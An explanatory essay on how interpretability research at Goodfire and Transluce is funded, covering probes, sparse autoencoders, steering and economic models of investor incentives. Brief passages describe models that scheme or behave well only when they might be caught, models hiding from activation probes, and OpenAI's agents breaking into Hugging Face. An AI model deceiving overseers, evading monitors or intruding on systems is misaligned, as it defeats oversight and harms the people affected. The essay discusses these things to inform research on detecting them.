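# Interpretability startups, nonprofit labs and the expectations of those who fund them

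## Interpretability research outside the large AI labs, and how it is paid for

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an AI model from what happens inside it. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "frontier labs"), have had interpretability teams for years, and university groups have worked on the same problems. Since 2024, some of the work has moved to startups funded by venture investors and independent nonprofit labs that depend on donations. Goodfire, in San Francisco, is the best known of the startups. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, started a few months after it. Investors and donors expect different things for their money, and people in the field disagree about whether these expectations help or distort the research.

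Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a modern AI model by hand. A neural network is a large collection of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers choose the layout and the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths until the model produces the desired outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need to design only this training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it, but the numbers are not labelled to show what they do.

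A network may not use the method a person would. Researchers who took apart a small network that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) found that it had learned a technique based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would just carry digits. Studying neurons one at a time also reveals little, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept is a pattern across many neurons and only a few concepts are present at once.

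### Features, probes, autoencoders and steering

While a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number, called its activation. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers give a three-neuron model many texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). If that pattern reliably appears when the text is about cats, it is a feature, which is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

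A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the cat pattern, here (0.8, 0, 0.35), and adds the results. A text with the activation (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.585, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. With a threshold of 0.3, the probe flags only the first text as being about cats. Real probes use thousands of numbers, and researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples instead of taking a plain average.

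Probes are crude, but they take little compute and researchers still use them daily. Anthropic built one to detect whether its model Claude Mythos registered that it was in a test, and got a positive reading between 8% and 17% of the time. But a probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. If a model uses different patterns to represent cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, a probe built from examples about pets may miss the metaphors. Probes also detect correlations, so a probe can find a property in the activations that the model doesn't use.

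A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, usually with many more features than there are neurons. If the list for the toy model includes the cat pattern, the autoencoder might rewrite (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) as 0.75 of "cat", which accounts for (0.6, 0, 0.26) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.1, 0.04). Training reduces the remainder while keeping the number of active features small. Afterwards people, or more often another AI model, label each feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

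What an autoencoder fails to reproduce matters a good deal in a real model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with an approximation produced by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it was trained on. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

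According to Astral Codex Ten, the first successes with such feature maps came in 2023 and were followed by tens of millions of dollars in funding. Enthusiasm then faded. Different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, and a feature labelled "God" responded to any vaguely awe-inspiring text and to some unrelated text. The maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Investors were therefore funding interpretability startups in 2024 and 2025 while the field's favourite tool was coming into doubt.

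Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Adding half of the cat pattern to the activation of the second text above, (0.1, 0.9, 0), changes it to (0.5, 0.9, 0.175) and raises the probe's score from 0.08 to 0.46. The rest of the network then computes from the altered numbers. In a demonstration described by Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of startups, Goodfire set features for celebrity and fame to negative values in a language model. The model then described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and gave no biography. Steering also tests a feature in a way that a probe alone cannot, because a change in the output is evidence that the model uses the pattern.

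None of this is a full explanation yet. Mechanistic interpretability, in the strict sense, means finding the computations that turn one set of activations into the next, but a list of features identifies only what those computations use.

Interpretability methods can help find faults in models. For example, image models have learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which testing on more photographs of the same kind would never reveal. A probe can also run alongside a deployed model and flag harmful requests as they arrive. Auditors could check for deception by looking for cases where features related to deception are active but the model's answer shows no sign of it. Developers might use the same information to change a model's behaviour, either by steering it or by controlling what it learns during training.

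The last use is scientific. Goodfire's researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA. They found features that match known landmarks in genomes, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in its final RNA message and the parts it cuts out. The hope is that the same procedure will reveal biology that nobody knows yet.

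These uses do not all have an obvious buyer. A company whose chatbot misbehaves will pay for a repair, and a drug developer may pay for new biology. It is less clear who would pay for an audit that could embarrass the developer, or for slow work on what a feature is, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's most significant open questions. They say that one understands a network if one can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Paying customers can judge whether a practical goal has been met, but few will check whether the predictions hold on arbitrary inputs.

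### Goodfire and Transluce

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho, the chief executive, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had founded. McGrath, the chief scientist, had helped start the interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, gave its mission as advancing "humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". In its later *About Us*, Goodfire says it aims to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI", and by 2026 it was describing its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. The later statements clearly put more emphasis on design, but the change in wording may exaggerate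 the change in aims, since Goodfire had already promised developers tools for editing models in the 2024 announcement.

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, the chief executive, is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT, where she worked on AI agents that carry out interpretability research. In its founding letter, Transluce set out to build "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems" and to steer those systems in the public interest. Its main argument was that companies building AI cannot be the chief judges of its safety, because their commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. Transluce is a charity under American tax law and releases open-source tools. Besides interpretability in the narrow sense, it investigates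 incidents involving AI agents, evaluates models from the outside, and trains specialised models to answer questions about other models' behaviour.

Goodfire and Transluce both now work with OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI gave them and two other outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. It was under political pressure after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish its findings. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as intended. The other two organisations are METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in evaluating AI models.

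### Shares and donations

A venture investor gives a startup money in exchange for shares. The startup pays no interest and normally never repays the money. The investor profits only if someone later pays more for the shares, usually when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Most startups never reach either point on good terms, so the few that do have to make up for the rest, and investors look for companies that might become worth many times what they paid. A company that did excellent research and earned a modest, steady income would disappoint them.

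Startups raise money from investors in rounds. A seed round pays for a team and an early version of the idea, a Series A for turning it into a business, and a Series B for expanding that business, though the labels are used loosely. Each round normally sets a new share price, which implies a valuation for the whole company. Goodfire raised its seed round in August 2024, its Series A in April 2025 and its Series B in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put the company's value after the Series B at $1.25 billion, so the new investors' $150 million bought about 12% of it. That valuation reflects what some investors were willing to pay for shares, not Goodfire's cash or earnings.

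In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* made it clearer how such a bet might pay off. At $5 billion, a 12% stake would fetch $600 million, four times its cost in well under a year (setting aside any special terms attached to the shares). No sale followed. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. That reason is commercial, so a high enough offer would overcome it.

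Donors get no shares and expect no repayment, but they choose which grants to renew, so a nonprofit also has funders to please. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any funding that would give a funder editorial control over Transluce's outputs or forbid it an area of research, but the policy cannot ensure that donors will give again.

In practice the two kinds of money mix. Nonprofits can also earn income from customers or contracts. Transluce said in an appeal to donors that such income made up about a fifth of its funding, and that donations let it serve the public interest when commercial incentives conflict with it. Frontier labs and their staff fund both startups and nonprofits. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's Series A, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are among Transluce's donors. Eric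 Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invested in Goodfire's Series B, and Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences.

People disagree about whether the need to satisfy customers and investors rewards work on understanding models or distorts it. Ho argued in December 2023, before Goodfire existed, that for-profit companies could grow far faster than nonprofits and draw on a different pool of money, and that solving customers' immediate safety problems would put them in a position to tackle the long-term ones. Sceptics reply that investors who need the company to be sold or listed at a much higher price will push researchers towards whatever sells soonest and away from questions that no customer is asking. Steinhardt and Schwettmann argue that the public needs to be able to check what AI companies say about their own models,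 and they want donors to pay for the tools because commercial incentives will not always favour such scrutiny.

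## The case that paying customers make interpretability research better

The view that commerce is good for interpretability began as an argument about money. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Ho (2023) argued that companies could do a lot for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He posted it on 14 December on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had left RippleMatch that year because he feared a catastrophe caused by AI, and he planned to start an organisation in the new year.

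Ho thought companies could add to the work of nonprofits and government regulation, though he did not think they were inherently better. A company with venture funding could grow much faster than a nonprofit, whose growth is limited by its donors, and investors would fund organisations that donors could not afford. Companies would also attract people who might not otherwise work on the problem. He acknowledged that any one venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success.

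The plan also needed customers. Going by finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk management and compliance, so the market would grow along with AI. Startups would begin with the safety problems businesses already had, which would put them in a position to work on the long-term ones. Interpretability software was one of eleven ideas on his list. He imagined tools, probably open-source, that would speed up research, with businesses paying for support and security. He thought regulation might eventually require companies to use such tools.

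Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research raised the most detailed objection in the comments under Ho's post. He wrote that an organisation might sell a product purely to subsidise its safety research, then move its talent to the product because the company's survival depends on it. Another might set out to test the most advanced models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, but find that only a few companies make them while many businesses will pay for tests of ordinary ones. Hobbhahn thought each step would be easy to justify at the time, but the company would end up with investors who had come only for the product and staff who wanted only to ship it. He concluded that profitable safety work was possible but hard.

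Another commenter replied that this amounted to saying that researchers would do better work if they didn't have to worry about profits. The commenter said this was true but didn't help someone with no other source of funding, and safety research was short of money. The reply is good, but it only shows that customer-funded research is better than no research. The claim that customers make the research better needs a further argument.

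*AI safety needs startups*, a later LessWrong post, asks for examples in response to the worry that companies will abandon their mission. Its strongest example is Anthropic, which began explicitly as a safety company and now clearly speeds up frontier AI development, though it has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The post does not find enough other cases to call mission drift a structural flaw. That may be right, but few safety startups have existed long enough to drift very far.

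### New money and new people

Ho was mostly right about the money. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, another later post, also suggested that more funding might be available as investment than as donations. Goodfire has raised most of its money from venture firms, which probably wouldn't have given the same sums to a charity. Anthropic might have paid for similar research without asking for shares, but it put in only $1 million of the $50 million Series A, as Balsam said in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

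The evidence that companies like Goodfire add researchers to the field is more mixed. In Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. By March 2026 Goodfire, less than two years old, had quickly grown to about 40 employees, including engineers and others who don't do research. But when Ho described the team in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, several of the people he named were already well known in the field. Besides McGrath, they included Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, and Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, who came from Apollo Research. A researcher who moves from Apollo to Goodfire may get more engineers and computing power, but the move doesn't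 increase the number of researchers in the field. Ho also mentioned scientists from other areas, such as Owen Lewis, who had worked on coding agents at Google, and hires like these support his argument much better.

Ho cares about speed because he sees a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of AI models. He wants researchers to understand the models before companies widely deploy superintelligent ones, and he told Sequoia Capital that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028. If he is roughly right about the urgency, a few years of faster growth could be worth some distortion.

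### What customers can teach researchers

McGrath had a different reason for starting a company. According to Contrary Research, he left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability "useful". Goodfire has since claimed that usefulness also improves the science. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its Series B announcement from February 2026, said that the company's work would give it "empirical feedback from working on real models and applications". Balsam made the same point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview published the following month. He said Goodfire develops its methods "in interaction with the market" because that is how one finds out whether they work.

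McGrath's account of how interpretability goes wrong helps explain why this might be true. In the May 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he described two gaps between a model and a researcher's description of it. One is whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. The other is the label given to a feature, which may be wrong even if the feature is real. McGrath called the usual way of labelling features a little primitive.

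Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to stop giving medical advice, and a researcher finds a feature labelled "medical advice" that actually responds to any text in a formal tone. A few well-chosen examples could make the label look convincing in a paper. But when the hospital suppresses the feature, the chatbot starts writing sloppy letters to patients and still gives medical advice in casual language. When the hospital complains, the researcher will learn that something is wrong, but someone will still have to do the slower scientific work of finding out whether the label was bad or the autoencoder missed part of the computation.

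In Goodfire's work with the company Prima Mente, an explanation faced a useful test. Prima Mente had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and Goodfire concluded that it relied mostly on the length of the fragments. The two companies then built a much simpler statistical model around fragment length, which should have failed if length were irrelevant. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the simple model recovered much of the original's performance and did better than published methods on a separate group of patients. This result shows that fragment length predicts the disease, but not that the original model uses it in the way Goodfire described. Balsam also called the work a pilot study that needs more patients.

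Working with real models is different from having paying customers. Ho argued in Goodfire's essay that scientific models are good places to test interpretability methods because they usually learn from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can compare what they find with known facts. Goodfire did this with Evo 2 by matching features to known landmarks in genomes. But a university group or a donor-funded lab could run the same kind of test if it had a serious model and some established biology to check against. Customers do bring private models and problems that researchers wouldn't think of. They also notice failures that researchers writing a paper have some incentive to overlook.

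Customers, however, notice whether their model improved and may not care how. Balsam said in March 2026 that much of Goodfire's work in adapting models for customers still used "more traditional training techniques", and that the company wanted to move towards methods based on interpretability over time. When traditional techniques satisfy a customer, that shows Goodfire has good engineers but provides no evidence about interpretability. The best evidence for the feedback argument would be a method that Goodfire changed or dropped because it failed for a customer, but the Series B announcement gives no such example.

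### The advantages of an outside company

Frontier labs also have real models, and more of them than anyone else. When Sequoia Capital asked Ho why interpretability needed a separate company, he replied that researchers inside a lab usually study that lab's own models, while Goodfire could study models of language, images, video and genomes, as well as networks with different designs, and combine what it learned. He also thought the field needed a third party's perspective.

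How much researchers can learn about chatbots from a genome model depends partly on universality, the hypothesis that different networks tend to learn similar features and computations. Ho gave the example of image models that contain computations very like those in the human visual cortex. If universality holds widely, studying many kinds of models is a scientific advantage. It probably holds better for general features, such as how networks represent quantities, than for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as deceiving users, since a DNA model has no users to deceive.

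An independent company can also help organisations that a frontier lab's interpretability team is unlikely to help. A hospital or a bank can't ask Anthropic's researchers to analyse its model, but it can hire Goodfire. Balsam said in the March 2026 interview that Goodfire's deals start in the seven figures, so for now only large organisations with at least a million dollars to spend can do this. An outside company also needs a frontier lab's permission to study its unreleased models, which OpenAI gave Goodfire in November 2026.

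### Whether short-term and long-term problems overlap

The weakest part of the argument is Ho's assumption that solving today's safety problems prepares a company for later, more dangerous ones. This is quite plausible for some products. A business with a public chatbot wants to know when a user asks for something harmful, or when the model is about to reveal private data or discuss a forbidden topic. Balsam explained to The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 why such businesses struggle. They usually start by adding rules to the model's instructions, but the model performs worse as the list grows. They can pay for a second large model to check the first, but a business with 1,000 rules must either run many checks or group the rules together, which makes the checker perform worse too. Training a small, specialised checker takes data and expertise that many of them lack.

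A probe avoids much of this cost because each extra check requires only a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed. Balsam admitted that users can still get around such checks.

A frontier lab that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon has much the same problem as a bank with a chatbot. Both must catch rare unwanted requests cheaply, without blocking ordinary users, even when people disguise what they want. Both can write and label example requests, then count how many a probe gets wrong. Progress on the bank's problem would probably help the lab.

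Detecting a model that hides its aims is much harder to sell and to test. If a model has learned to behave well whenever someone might catch it misbehaving, the bank sees a chatbot that works and has no reason to pay for a repair. Researchers also lack reliable labels, because they can't tell which of the model's answers are sincere. They can train a model to deceive and test a probe on it, but a model that developed hidden aims on its own might represent them differently.

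Goodfire's 2025 essay lists scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, among the problems that are difficult to monitor without looking inside the model. Yet in the 2023 post, Ho expected that most of what companies would pay to monitor would be "mundane". So customers have little reason to ask for monitoring of scheming, which only interpretability may be able to provide.

Goodfire's current work on training fits this pattern. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't recommend using the company's training methods to make a model less deceptive. Goodfire was applying them to problems such as made-up facts, where it could measure the results carefully and little was at stake. He said these problems were not critical to most of the extreme scenarios. McGrath said nobody should use the methods on a frontier model yet, because they might spoil a lab's plan to keep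 interpretability as a final test of the model's safety. This caution is sensible, but it also means customers are giving Goodfire little feedback on the danger that made Ho leave his last company.

Balsam plans to work up from low stakes to high ones. Some of what Goodfire builds along the way should carry over, such as its software for reading activations from very large models and its staff's experience. Confidence in the methods carries over much less well, because people can check whether a method reduces made-up facts by looking the facts up, but they have no similar way to check a model's hidden aims.

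The frontier labs are the natural customers for tests of hidden aims. Ho's impression in 2023 was that they wanted outside help with red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), evaluations and labelled data. He thought this market was small, though each contract might be large. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire suggests that labs may now want more, but OpenAI made it under political pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. If demand arises that way, the long-term work depends on accidents and politics at least as much as on ordinary customers' needs.

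### How Goodfire's founders describe the balance

In March 2026, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and has invested in Goodfire, asked Balsam and McGrath whether they had any principles for balancing the need for revenue against sharing their methods. He said that a company worth over a billion dollars needs far more revenue than Goodfire had, while Goodfire's mission presumably requires it to spread its methods widely.

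Balsam replied that publishing was really important. Goodfire had described its work on made-up facts in enough detail for others to repeat it, and would say more about its other training methods as it became confident in them. McGrath was franker about the limits, and gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for holding results back. The safety reason was that researchers who publish each step of a promising method can't take the earlier steps back if the last one turns out to make it dangerous. He said he was being more "cagey" than felt natural to him as a scientist.

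Safety is a serious reason for a company to keep a result private, but it is also a convenient one, because outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage motivated the decision. A nonprofit lab could also withhold results for safety, but it would have less to gain from doing so.

Balsam's best argument was about incentives. Goodfire sells monitoring, which works only if a model's activations remain readable. A training method that taught models to hide from probes would ruin one of the company's products, so its commercial interest here matches the public's. In 2023, Ho had recommended that such a company make its money, as far as possible, in ways consistent with its mission. This protection is incomplete, because a customer who buys a probe that flags private data will notice if that probe stops working, but may never notice if the model gets better at hiding something that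 no product is built to detect.

Balsam gave assurances that if Goodfire solved alignment, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit, and that if its methods proved dangerous, it would make "the appropriate decisions". He may well mean it, but in 2023 Hobbhahn worried about well-meaning people making a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable. A promise about what the company would do after solving alignment doesn't help much with those.

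### What would count against the view

Changes in Goodfire's research as its revenue grows would test this view better than the company going out of business, since Ho never claimed that most such companies would succeed. If customers do improve the research, Goodfire should be able to name methods it abandoned or rebuilt because they failed on a customer's model, and the new versions should beat simpler techniques when outsiders test them. It would count against the view if customers mostly paid for ordinary training with interpretability attached, or if explanations that had satisfied them kept failing on new data.

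The overlap between short-term and long-term safety can be judged by how many Goodfire researchers work on problems like hidden aims, and how much computing power they get. If their number rose, Ho could fairly call that a success even if their share of the company fell, because he argued in 2023 that companies would add to the total. If their number stayed flat or fell while Goodfire's sales multiplied, Hobbhahn would have been right, even if everyone in the company still believed in the mission.

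## The case that investors pull research off course

Investors can influence a startup's research before it has any customers, because its founders have to convince them that the company will become worth far more than they invest. The essay *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* includes objections to safety companies, among them one from Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety. Woods wrote that nonprofits "slightly distort" incentives while for-profits "massively distort" them, and that speed doesn't matter if the direction is wrong.

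Investors could pull research off course by influencing which topics a company studies, how much it keeps secret, how strongly it states its results, and how long its researchers get to finish. A company could have one of these problems without the others. For example, it could publish everything but study only what sells.

### Topics that sell soon

A company that needs revenue before its next funding round will favour problems that customers will pay to solve now. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that safety has to become part of how the AI industry makes money, but accepts that purely profit-driven solutions probably won't address some of the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

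Economists have shown that rewards can skew what people work on, as well as affect how hard they work, even when the person paying wants every task done well. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can't measure them all equally well. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

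Suppose an interpretability company asks a researcher to improve a customer metric, such as how often a chatbot makes up facts, and also to understand why it makes them up. Nobody can measure progress on the second task from week to week. In the long run, an extra hour on the metric is worth $100 to the company, and an extra hour on understanding is worth $150. On a fixed salary, the researcher is happy to do some of both. But attention is limited, so each extra hour on the metric takes 0.6 hours away from understanding.

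The company is deciding how much to pay as a bonus for each extra hour's worth of progress on the metric. That hour brings in $100 but costs 0.6 × $150 = $90 in lost understanding, so the net gain is $10. The researcher will keep adding hours until the next one is more trouble than the bonus is worth, which means the company should set the bonus at $10. In general:

best bonus = value of metric work − (understanding lost per hour of metric work × value of understanding)

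This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for a metric that measures the first task exactly. A manager who forgot about understanding would set the bonus at $100, ten times the right amount. If each hour on the metric displaced 0.8 hours of work on understanding, the company would lose $20 on every extra hour and would do better to pay no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result, that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed salary however accurate the metric is. This holds when the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided between tasks and the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task would then lead the worker to spend every hour on it, because hours spent on the other task earn nothing extra.

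Under the same formula, paying customers would help if their private models gave the researcher data that made the chatbot easier to understand. An hour on the metric might then add 0.2 hours' worth of understanding instead of taking some away, and the best bonus would be $100 + 0.2 × $150 = $130. So Ho and his critics could agree on the economics and still disagree about whether work for customers adds to understanding or displaces it. The answer probably varies by problem, and research on hidden aims is the least likely to benefit.

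Nobody knows the real numbers, and an hour spent on understanding has no market price. The model also assumes that the funder wants both tasks done. An investor who hopes to sell within a few years may care about understanding only as far as it raises the share price. Better measurement wouldn't solve this problem, because the investor and the researchers would want different things.

Founders can partly protect research from investor pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong incentives only for the first. A startup could give sales targets to the engineers who serve customers and keep a separate research group on fixed salaries. It would also have to separate decisions about computing power and promotions, since researchers respond to those as well as to pay.

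Giving researchers shares is another possible defence. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that fast-food chains owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so has a reason not to run it down for quick sales. Researchers with shares in an interpretability company have a similar reason to care about understanding, if whoever eventually buys the shares will pay for it. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion is a hint that some buyers might, though OpenAI could have wanted the team or its tools for other reasons.

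If investors are narrowing a company's research topics, we would expect the company to rarely start projects with no likely buyer, and its researchers to drop open questions when the customer who prompted them stops paying. A change of topic alone is weak evidence of this, because researchers also change topics for scientific reasons, as when many lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders.

Donors can steer research badly too. *AI safety needs startups* points out that research directions and whole organisations can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers of a thesis, without proving useful to anyone who would apply the work. Grantmakers can't measure depth of understanding much better than customers can, and may reward the number of papers instead. But grantmakers who want understanding can at least ask independent researchers whether a project is producing any, which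 customers have no reason to do if their chatbot works.

### Research that is too early for a company

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) used another economic model in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* to ask when a line of research should move from academia to a company. In their model, academic scientists choose their own approach, while a company can order its scientists to take the one most likely to lead to a product. Scientists value the freedom to choose, so a company has to pay them more.

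Their condition takes only a few steps to derive. Let R be the pay a scientist could get in another profession, and z the extra pay the scientist would want for taking an unwelcome approach. There is a chance a that the scientist will prefer the practical approach anyway. That approach succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V. The alternative approach never leads to the product. Neither side knows the scientist's preference at the time of hiring, so the company must offer R + (1 − a)z to cover the risk. With one scientist, the expected gains are:

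- in academia, a × p × V − R
- in a company, p × V − R − (1 − a)z

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − a)(pV − z), so the company does better only if pV, the expected value of success, is greater than z, the price of making a scientist do unwelcome work.

At the last stage, V is the value of the finished product. At an earlier stage, success only earns the chance to attempt the next one, so V is much smaller. Suppose a product worth $37.5 million is three stages away, each with a 20% chance of success. R is $100,000 per stage, z is $300,000, and scientists prefer the practical approach half the time. The company then has to pay $250,000, and working backwards from the product gives these results:

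| Stage | Value of success | 20% of that value | Company's expected gain | Academia's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | $37.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.25 million | $3.65 million |
| Middle | $7.25 million | $1.45 million | $1.2 million | $625,000 |
| First | $1.2 million | $240,000 | −$10,000 | $20,000 |

The company is the better choice for the last two stages, where the expected value of success is well above $300,000. At the first stage that value is only $240,000, so a company would expect to lose money and wouldn't start. Academia would still make a small gain.

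Aghion and colleagues gave a longer example with eight stages, in which hiring more scientists improves the chance of success. The best plan keeps the first three stages in academia and has a 7.8% chance of producing the product. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, mostly because it can't afford many scientists so early. It hires about two for the second stage and has a 20% chance of completing it, compared with 50% in academia. But the example favors academia by assuming that its scientists cost nothing and that it can hire as many as it likes.

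The pay gap is the weak point in applying the model to real research. Aghion and colleagues' best evidence came from a study by Stern, who compared the job offers that each of a group of new biology PhDs received. It suggested that scientists give up roughly 20–30% of their salary for more freedom. In the table above, by contrast, the company pays two and a half times the academic salary. Academia can keep alive a line of research that a company would abandon only if a × z is greater than R. With a 25% pay gap, scientists would have to choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time without being told to. That seems high for early research, where it is often unclear which approach is practical.

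Aghion and colleagues replied that the measured pay gap understates the real one. Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists wouldn't join a company at any salary. The basic model also leaves out the cost of the managers who direct a company's scientists.

V is also very hard to estimate for interpretability. A drug has a likely price and a known series of trials, but nobody can say how many stages separate a theory of what features are from a reliable test for hidden aims, or what such a test would sell for. Much of the test's value might come from preventing a disaster, which a company can't charge for. Aghion and colleagues deliberately left such benefits out, to show that academia is useful even when a company could capture the full value of an idea. If a company can't, the argument for keeping early research out of companies is stronger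 than their formula suggests.

They also considered scientists who wander away from a project and find something better. In that version of the model, the company must make up for both the higher salaries and the new lines of research it will never start. This may be the most relevant part for interpretability, where researchers disagree even about the basic units they should study. A company that has promised investors a product based on one kind of unit can't easily change direction when a scientist comes to favor a different one.

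### What studies of venture capital have found

Aghion and colleagues found some support for this in a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, who followed 49 venture-backed companies from their first business plans until three years after they went public. Most of the companies were in biotechnology, software or information technology, and only one of the 49 changed its core line of business.

This fits the idea that companies develop their discoveries narrowly, but Aghion and colleagues admitted that it was not a sharp test. Every company in the sample had succeeded well enough to go public, so the study leaves out those that changed direction and then failed or sold themselves to a larger firm. A company can also keep the same business while its research changes a great deal. If the result does apply to safety companies, it counts against one of the sceptics' fears, that startups will drift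 from their original plans. Investors would then steer research mostly before a company starts, by choosing which plans to fund.

Lerner and Nanda (2020) warned in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of technologies meets the requirements of venture investors, which they saw as a problem for innovation in general. Interpretability software probably meets those requirements, because a small team can build a first version cheaply and soon learn from sales whether anyone wants it. Ten years of research on how networks represent concepts probably does not, partly because a typical venture fund has to return money to its own backers within about ten years.

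Investors who pay only for saleable interpretability can harm other research in the field if the startups they fund hire people who would otherwise have worked on it. The field is so small that a few hires could make a real difference. If the startups don't draw those people away, the other research is no worse off than before.

Lerner and Nanda were also concerned that a fairly small number of investors control a large share of the money for radical new technology and shape its direction. When so few people decide, a mistaken belief about which methods work can spread through a whole field's funding. They worried too that venture firms had relaxed their once intense attention to how companies are governed. Less supervision gives a research startup's founders more room to protect work that doesn't sell, but it also makes board members less likely to question an inflated claim.

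Lerner and Nanda cautioned that economists were still at an early stage in judging whether venture capital benefits society. The evidence also doesn't show that companies avoid basic research altogether. Aghion and colleagues cited a National Science Foundation survey in which private enterprises did more than 22% of basic research in the United States between 1993 and 1997. But that figure includes large companies with steady profits, which face much less pressure than startups to justify a new share price.

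### Methods as trade secrets

A startup whose main asset is a method has a good reason not to explain it, because investors are paying partly for something competitors don't have. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, an academic scientist publishes a result unless a company buys it, and a scientist who sells promises not to share the result with anyone else. The company can then develop it, but other researchers can't build on it.

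Biologists had this argument long before interpretability startups existed. Aghion and colleagues cited a warning by Heller and Eisenberg that the spread of property rights over early discoveries may block useful work later. But companies aren't alone in using secrecy and exclusive rights. After a 1980 law let American universities patent discoveries made with government money, patents granted to university scientists rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998.

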